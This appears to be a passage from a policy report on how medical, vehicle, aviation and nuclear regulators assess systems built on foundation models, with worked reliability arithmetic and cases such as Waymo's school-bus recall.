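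There is also good evidence that these models can help. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models in the British experiment. Much the same model therefore helped trained clinicians but did little for the public. Its exam score could not have predicted both results, because the score contains no information about the user.

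These models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at asking about symptoms the patient forgot to mention. Makers would still have to measure that with real users, which strengthens the FDA's case for testing the finished device. Retrospective and shadow tests can't show what patients do with an answer, since no patient receives one. Tests with actors come closer to showing this, but an actor trained to describe symptoms consistently may give the device better information than a worried parent would. For a device that advises the public, a test with untrained users seems the minimum. Of the FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation, only the prospective study clearly provides one.

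The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier simply because patients use it. A tool that collects questions for the next appointment is indeed less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. But the British experiment is a reason for the FDA to presume higher risk at first and let makers rebut that presumption with their own user tests.

In the US, states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties. Unlike a doctor who has passed an exam, a model that has been updated is in effect a new candidate. The FDA suggests repeating the benchmark after changes.

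### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device closely after release. The maker might repeat the benchmark periodically, watch for drift in the inputs or outputs, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases.

Innolitics strongly supports this and has argued for it since 2024. It reasons that a study before release covers one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring can detect failures nobody predicted. Studies are also expensive for a company that has yet to sell anything. Innolitics is a consultancy for such companies, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument about unpredicted failures is sound, especially for devices with open-ended inputs. According to Lenz, the FDA has so far been reluctant to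 make this trade.

Testing fewer cases before release could expose patients to a higher rate of serious errors. If a maker tests 500 cases instead of 3,000 and finds no serious error, the highest error rate that the test can't rule out rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, or from 100 to 600 serious errors in 100,000 uses. If clinicians review a random 1% of cases after release, an average of 100 errors will have occurred by the time they review the first one, however common or rare errors are. If they recognise only four errors out of five, an average of 125 will have occurred by the time they recognise one.

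A hundred wrong answers about poison ivy may be acceptable if patients get a useful product sooner, but a hundred wrong answers about chest pain could include several deaths. The trade-off therefore makes most sense in the low-consequence part of the FDA's grid, or where reviewers can check nearly every case before anyone acts on it. Monitoring also requires finding out what happened to the patient. The maker of the wound device may never learn that a patient whose wound was "healing normally" went to another hospital with an infection.

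It is also uncertain whether makers would accept monitoring after sale in exchange for having to provide less evidence before it. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA earlier asked how to monitor AI devices in use, it received more than 100 comments. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups said that reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments. If the FDA relaxes the evidence it needs before sale, it will have to make monitoring a binding condition, with a stated error rate at which the maker must withdraw the device.

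### Britain and the European Union

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has approached the same problem through trials in its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024. There, makers and officials work out what evidence makers should provide for a new type of device. Taking part does not mean that a device has been approved. The pilot included two products based on language models. Software from Philips drafts the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's detailed findings, and AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. With SmartGuideline, the MHRA wanted to see whether restricting a model to trusted sources makes wrong answers less likely.

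Both products are easier to check than a general medical chatbot because a reviewer can compare the summary with the findings, or the answer with the guideline. Reviewers can catch invented statements fairly well this way, but omissions are harder to judge. If a summary leaves out a small lung nodule, the reviewer has to decide whether it was important enough to include. A second round of trials, announced in 2025, includes a tool that writes clinical notes.

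NHS England has gone further on such tools than the FDA. Its *Guidance on the Use of AI-enabled Ambient Scribing Products in Health and Care Settings* (2025) advises that software which uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to qualify as a medical device. Innolitics thinks a similar tool may not be a device under the FDA's paper. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because in Britain makers of devices in the lowest class generally declare compliance themselves.

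In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, rising to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses a language model and a curated collection of medical texts to answer clinicians' questions, received a class IIb certificate in 2025. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the maker doesn't have to publish results like those Aidoc published for its eleven findings.

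## How vehicle, aviation and nuclear regulators assess these models

Aidoc could test its software one finding at a time because its list had only eleven findings. Nobody can write such a list for driving, and the newest international rules for driverless vehicles instead require the maker to argue that the whole vehicle drives safely and to report what happens after release. Aviation and nuclear regulators usually want to trace the designers' intentions to each component, which makes a pretrained model much harder to get approved.

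### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted these rules on June 24, 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two parallel regulations because countries belong to two treaties. Under the older treaty, whose members include the EU, the UK and Japan, authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The US, China and Canada belong only to the newer one, under which a country that votes for a rule promises to consider it for its own law. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that all six support the rules and that they enter into force in late July 2026.

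According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a database entry on the proposal, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report on them.

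To assess how a driverless car responds to a half-hidden roadworks sign, engineers might simulate the scene thousands of times, varying the positions of a van and workers. They would run a few track tests with a real van to check that the simulator is realistic, and use road tests to look for situations that nobody thought to simulate. The safety case would explain why all this is enough. An auditor would check whether near-miss reports reach the engineers who could act on them, and monitoring would show whether cars in service still pass workers too fast.

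The draft rules for autonomous vehicles contain few fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that prepared the drafts, told a UN session in March that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. Draft guidance explains how a system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations, how to show that a simulation is credible, and which occurrences a manufacturer must report.

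Since these duties apply to the driving system as a whole, a maker can in principle meet them without a specification for every component, so an approved vehicle could contain a foundation model. The authority then has the difficult task of judging an argument that the maker wrote, and two authorities could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same argument. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations but called them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

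These rules would not cover the carmaker's speed model, because the driver is still expected to watch the road. UN Regulation No. 171 covers such driver assistance and leaves the driver responsible.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They combine an audit of the manufacturer with tests and in-service reporting, and they originally limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Unusually, they also give an indicative figure for the risk that might be acceptable when a system first enters the market, about one death in 10 million hours of operation.

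By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the EU's figure would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. So the largest published record would be too short even if nobody had died, and a new company would have almost no record. A maker can support a claim to meet the figure only by combining simulation, tests of less serious events and arguments about the design, so it needs a safety case even where the regulator gives a number.

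Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents. The government planned to allow small passenger services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to bring the Act's main provisions into force in the second half of 2027.

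British courts already use almost the same phrase to decide whether a person drove dangerously. But a court judges one drive after it has happened, with witnesses and often a video, while the authority has to judge millions of drives in advance. It therefore needs the kind of comparison the carmaker considered for its speed model, and has to decide which drivers count as careful.

In the US, makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards covers how well a computer drives, so a foundation model has not needed federal approval to drive a car. NHTSA, the road safety agency, acts mainly once vehicles are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and it can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Some states add their own conditions.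 California requires one permit to test driverless cars and another to deploy them.

### Waymo's foundation model on the road

Waymo described in December 2025 how it uses a foundation model in its robotaxis. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A second, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini and tuned on Waymo's driving data, handles rare scenes that need more interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed another network that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. Waymo trains very large versions of these networks and uses them to train smaller ones that can run in a vehicle. An onboard validation layer then checks each proposed path.

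The model has a larger role than the speed model because it both helps perceive the scene and proposes the movement. The validation layer is a runtime monitor, and its value depends on how often it misses a bad path when the model has also misread the scene. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in the most serious crashes, which is strong evidence about the whole vehicle but does not show how often the monitor misses such paths. A regulator that looks only at the vehicle does not need to know that rate.

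The crash figures did not show that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses, sometimes after stopping first. By late November, the city's school district had counted 19 cases that school year. In one, a car moved off while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December, having already updated their software, but the district reported at least five cases after the company said it had made changes to fix the problem.

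The requirement was clear, and nobody had specified "stop, then go while the arm is still out". Waymo's public account does not establish that the foundation model was responsible, since conventional software for deciding when to move off could have caused the same behaviour. The case still shows a weakness in monitoring by crash counts. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not add to the count. The district found the violations because its buses carry cameras. A regulator that relies on reports after release therefore has to require reports of dangerous acts as well as injuries, and should preferably have a source of information other than the maker.

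A power cut across a large part of San Francisco that December left Waymo cars standing still at junctions. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this, and so many asked at once that a queue formed. Waymo said its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, so the rule worked well for most individual cars. The problem arose because many cars applied it at the same time, which neither a road test with one vehicle nor a specification of the model would have covered.

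### Why DO-178C does not fit a learned model

Aircraft makers have to justify their software in detail. Under DO-178C, they first assign it a level from A to E according to how serious a failure would be. They then trace requirements to code and tests, and look for code that the tests never reach.

This last check tells engineers very little about a neural network. Each unit in a simple network calculates

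y = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x values are its inputs and the weights w and the number b come from training. A program can run the whole network by repeating a few lines that multiply, add and compare. A single photograph exercises nearly all of them, so the test report would show almost complete coverage after one test. What the network does with a second photograph depends on the weights, which the program reads as data. Engineers could instead try to cover every combination of units that are on (above zero) or off, but 1,000 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

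The difficulty in assessing these models begins before testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links between requirements and implementation as "broken" for learned systems. The speed model has the same gap between its broad requirements and its parameters. Engineers can still show that the onboard software and chips compute exactly the network that training produced, but they can't trace that network back to what the aircraft needs.

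The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate. They require equipment to perform its intended function and failures to be mitigated to an acceptable level, and they are general enough to include learned systems. However, the existing guidance on how to show compliance falls short. The agency also doubts that analysts can complete a failure modes and effects analysis when they may be unable to identify the abnormal behaviour. It suggests stress testing the component extensively, then testing it further in the system and the aircraft.

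Aviation already uses some machine learning. The FAA gives the example of the latest collision avoidance standard, which uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning in place of rules that people had designed around scenarios. But that system has a narrow job, with a few inputs, such as the height and speed of two aircraft, and a few outputs, such as advice to climb or descend. A foundation model that interprets camera images in the same cockpit would have far more possible inputs, and much of its behaviour would come from data unrelated to flying.

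### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. The planned standard is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It leaves the existing standards for the aircraft and its ordinary software in place and adds a process for a "machine learning constituent", a bounded package of one or more models with the data processing they need. The designers of the wider system set the package's requirements for performance and data quality.

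SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first issue to models trained by supervised learning that stop learning before use, and excludes functions above assurance level C. The following table shows what the level C limit means. The probabilities are the usual ceilings for the matching class of failure on large airliners, and the last column applies the zero-failure rule to them.

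| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Usual ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Regulators normally set failure probabilities for equipment as a whole, not for its software. For software, they ask for more rigorous development as the assurance level rises. Still, level C is roughly where statistical testing stops being practical. SAE International and EUROCAE explain the limit more generally, as a way to keep the uncertainty of a new technology from creating too much risk.

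A camera system that helps a pilot find the runway in haze might stay within the limit if the pilot could easily land without it, but a system that landed the aircraft alone would not. The limit on learning methods is probably harder for a foundation model to meet. Pretraining by next-token prediction uses no labels supplied by people, so it isn't supervised learning in the usual sense. An applicant could tune the model on labelled pictures of runways and argue that the final stage was supervised, but most of the behaviour would still come from pretraining. Nothing in the published scope suggests that this would be acceptable.

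The presentation also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, while equating safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means "within the permitted error rate". A runway detector that misses one runway in 10,000 could then be correct even though it is known to fail sometimes. This differs considerably from DO-178C, under which a known failure to meet a requirement is a defect to fix or justify.

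The committee is also behind schedule. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and publication was planned for June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. A second edition is meant to add methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

### EASA's proposals

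Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is meanwhile working on binding rules. In a paper for the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of a learned system may be difficult to describe fully through the "flow-down of requirements". Applicants would therefore have to provide other evidence. They would state what the system is for and where it may operate, and show that the data represent those conditions and that the model works on new data and tolerates disturbances. They would also need a realistic role for the human, since EASA says that merely placing a person in the loop is not enough, and a plan for detecting deterioration in service.

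EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, setting general standards for AI systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply these standards to areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later.

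In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest concept paper on AI, which goes further than its proposed rules (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. According to a blogger's summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it also covers large language models and would allow bought-in ones, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. A concept paper is not law, and an applicant can't use it to demand approval.

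In the same summary, the paper uses the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't show which requirement produced an output can at least show that the output came from conditions the system was meant to handle. This is a sensible way to exclude cases the developers never tested, such as snow on a runway, but it helps much less with errors within the declared conditions. A detector approved for light haze might still mistake a long straight road beside an airport for the runway in those conditions. The half-hidden sign was likewise well within the speed model's domain.

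Under the concept paper's proposal, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. There is a good case for this, because withholding a warning system that would prevent accidents also leads to deaths. But although a system that prevents ten accidents and causes one is worth having, its developers would still need to understand the one it causes, and the lower level would require them to examine it less.

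### What aviation could approve now

Language models are easiest to use in aviation away from the aircraft. According to EASA's paper, a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer could use a model to draft a maintenance instruction, then check every torque value and part number against the design data. If the engineer relied on the draft without that check, the tool would need qualification to match the risk.

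Applicants are already trying to go further. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten AI systems from 50 submissions to show at its September conference. One was FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew organise information and compare options in the cockpit. Its maker stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. That lowers the consequences of an error only if the pilot has the time and information to notice it, and crews may not have both when they most want advice.

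The FAA has no general approval route for learned systems. It works with companies project by project, using issue papers that set out how a particular applicant can show compliance. It recommends starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and with experimental aircraft and small drones, then moving to more critical functions as experience grows. It distinguishes models that are fixed before flight from those that keep learning in use, and regards assurance of models that keep learning as a research topic. Every new version of a fixed model has to go through safety assurance again.

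The roadmap does not exclude pretrained models by name, but it holds the designer responsible for assuring the AI, which is difficult for a company that licensed its model and has never seen the training data. On September 28, 2026, FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications confidently. A company might therefore get approval for a foundation model in a minor function on a particular aircraft, but it has no accepted method to follow for a function that could cause a crash.

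### Two lines of justification in British nuclear plants

British nuclear operators have to justify computer-based safety systems in two ways. They must demonstrate production excellence, which means that every stage of development was done well, from the first specification to the installed system. They must also provide independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the development team thoroughly assess whether the finished system is fit for its purpose and may find problems the developers missed.

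A simple shutdown function shows how the two support each other. Suppose a computer must shut the reactor down when a temperature exceeds 350°C. For production excellence, the operator shows who wrote and reviewed the requirement and how the code implements it. An independent team then analyses the code and tests it at 349, 350 and 351°C. The team doesn't need to test it at 412°C, because the code contains only one comparison and they can see that every temperature above 350°C gives the same result.

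Now suppose the operator wants a vision-language model to check ultrasound images of welds for cracks. The plant and task are invented, but Adelard lists inspection data among the likely nuclear uses of AI, and explains in its report for the regulator why both lines of justification are difficult to make.

Production excellence normally means following accepted standards and good practice. Adelard finds it hard to say what good practice would be for AI, because development is often experimental and varies with the algorithm, the data and the available computing power. Any definition could also soon be out of date. A deeper problem is that good practice works by removing faults stage by stage, as when a design review catches a mistake in the requirements or a code review catches one in the design. There is no document between the labelled images and the trained weights in which a reviewer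 could find such a mistake. The operator would have no records of the pretraining, and even excellent records of the rest would give it little reason to believe that the model finds small cracks.

The independent team can prove that the program running the model will not crash or divide by zero, but it can often check the trained model itself only by feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs. Even if the model finds cracks of 4 and 6 millimetres, the team can't conclude that it would find one of 5 millimetres. Adelard says AI outputs are often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", with exceptions between the tested points. To show by testing alone that the model misses fewer than one crack in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 cracked welds that resemble those in the plant, but a well-run plant has very few cracked welds.

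The two lines also stop being separate. In a conventional system, the independent team can use the developers' specification to choose tests likely to reveal faults. Here, both teams would have to rely on collections of weld images, quite possibly from the same inspection company. If that company never photographed cracks in one type of steel, the gap would affect both the training and the independent check. The independent team should therefore make or collect its own specimens before seeing the developers' data.

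The British approach doesn't rule out foundation models by name. Adelard expects AI-based systems to need the same two lines of justification as other computer systems, and each operator has to make the case for its own plant. The evidence for both would be very weak if a model were directly involved in shutting down a reactor. The weld reader is more realistic if it only adds a second opinion and a qualified inspector still examines every image. Many of the proposed uses Adelard reviewed are in design and maintenance, where people may be able to check an output before it is used. A system that keeps learning in service is much less likely to be acceptable, because the operator would have to show that every possible change was safe.

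Other countries have not settled the matter. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper that sets out considerations for developers but is not an approval procedure.

### Failure rates, data and fallbacks compared

The three sectors tolerate different failure rates, have different amounts of experience, and can do different things when a model fails:

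| | Driverless cars | Airliners | Nuclear shutdown systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a tolerated rate | 1 death in 10 million hours (the EU's indicative figure) | 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 1 failure in 10,000 demands (the original target for Sizewell B's computer-based system) |
| Operating data | Hundreds of millions of driverless miles, mostly from one company | Tens of millions of flight hours a year, but almost none with a learned system in control | Very few real demands, though engineers can simulate them |
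| Fallback | Usually slow down and stop | The crew or another system, since the aircraft has to keep flying | Shut the reactor down and keep cooling it |

The first row uses three different units, so its numbers can't be compared directly. If a reactor needs its shutdown system once a year, one failure in 10,000 demands means one in 10,000 years, or about 88 million hours. That is stricter than the figure for cars but less strict than the one for airliners. It is also easier to test than either, because 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would be enough. For a foundation model, the hard parts would be showing that the simulated demands resemble real ones and supplying the missing production evidence.

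Cars suit foundation models best because they can usually stop, and a company can learn from many small failures before a serious one occurs. This partly explains why such models reached public roads first. Regulators' requirements also differ. The US federal system requires no advance approval of driving software, and American cities had driverless taxis long before the UN adopted its rules. An airline could not have gathered equivalent experience with passengers on board, because it would have needed approval before the first flight.

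A good fallback allows a model to be less reliable, but only if the model's mistakes don't trigger the fallback too often. Suppose an operator lets a foundation model adjust a reactor's cooling during normal operation, with a conventional shutdown system as the fallback. If the plant normally needs the shutdown system once a year and the model's mistakes add ten more demands, it is needed eleven times a year. The system still works 9,999 times out of 10,000, but the expected time until it fails to shut the reactor down when needed falls from 10,000 years to about 900.
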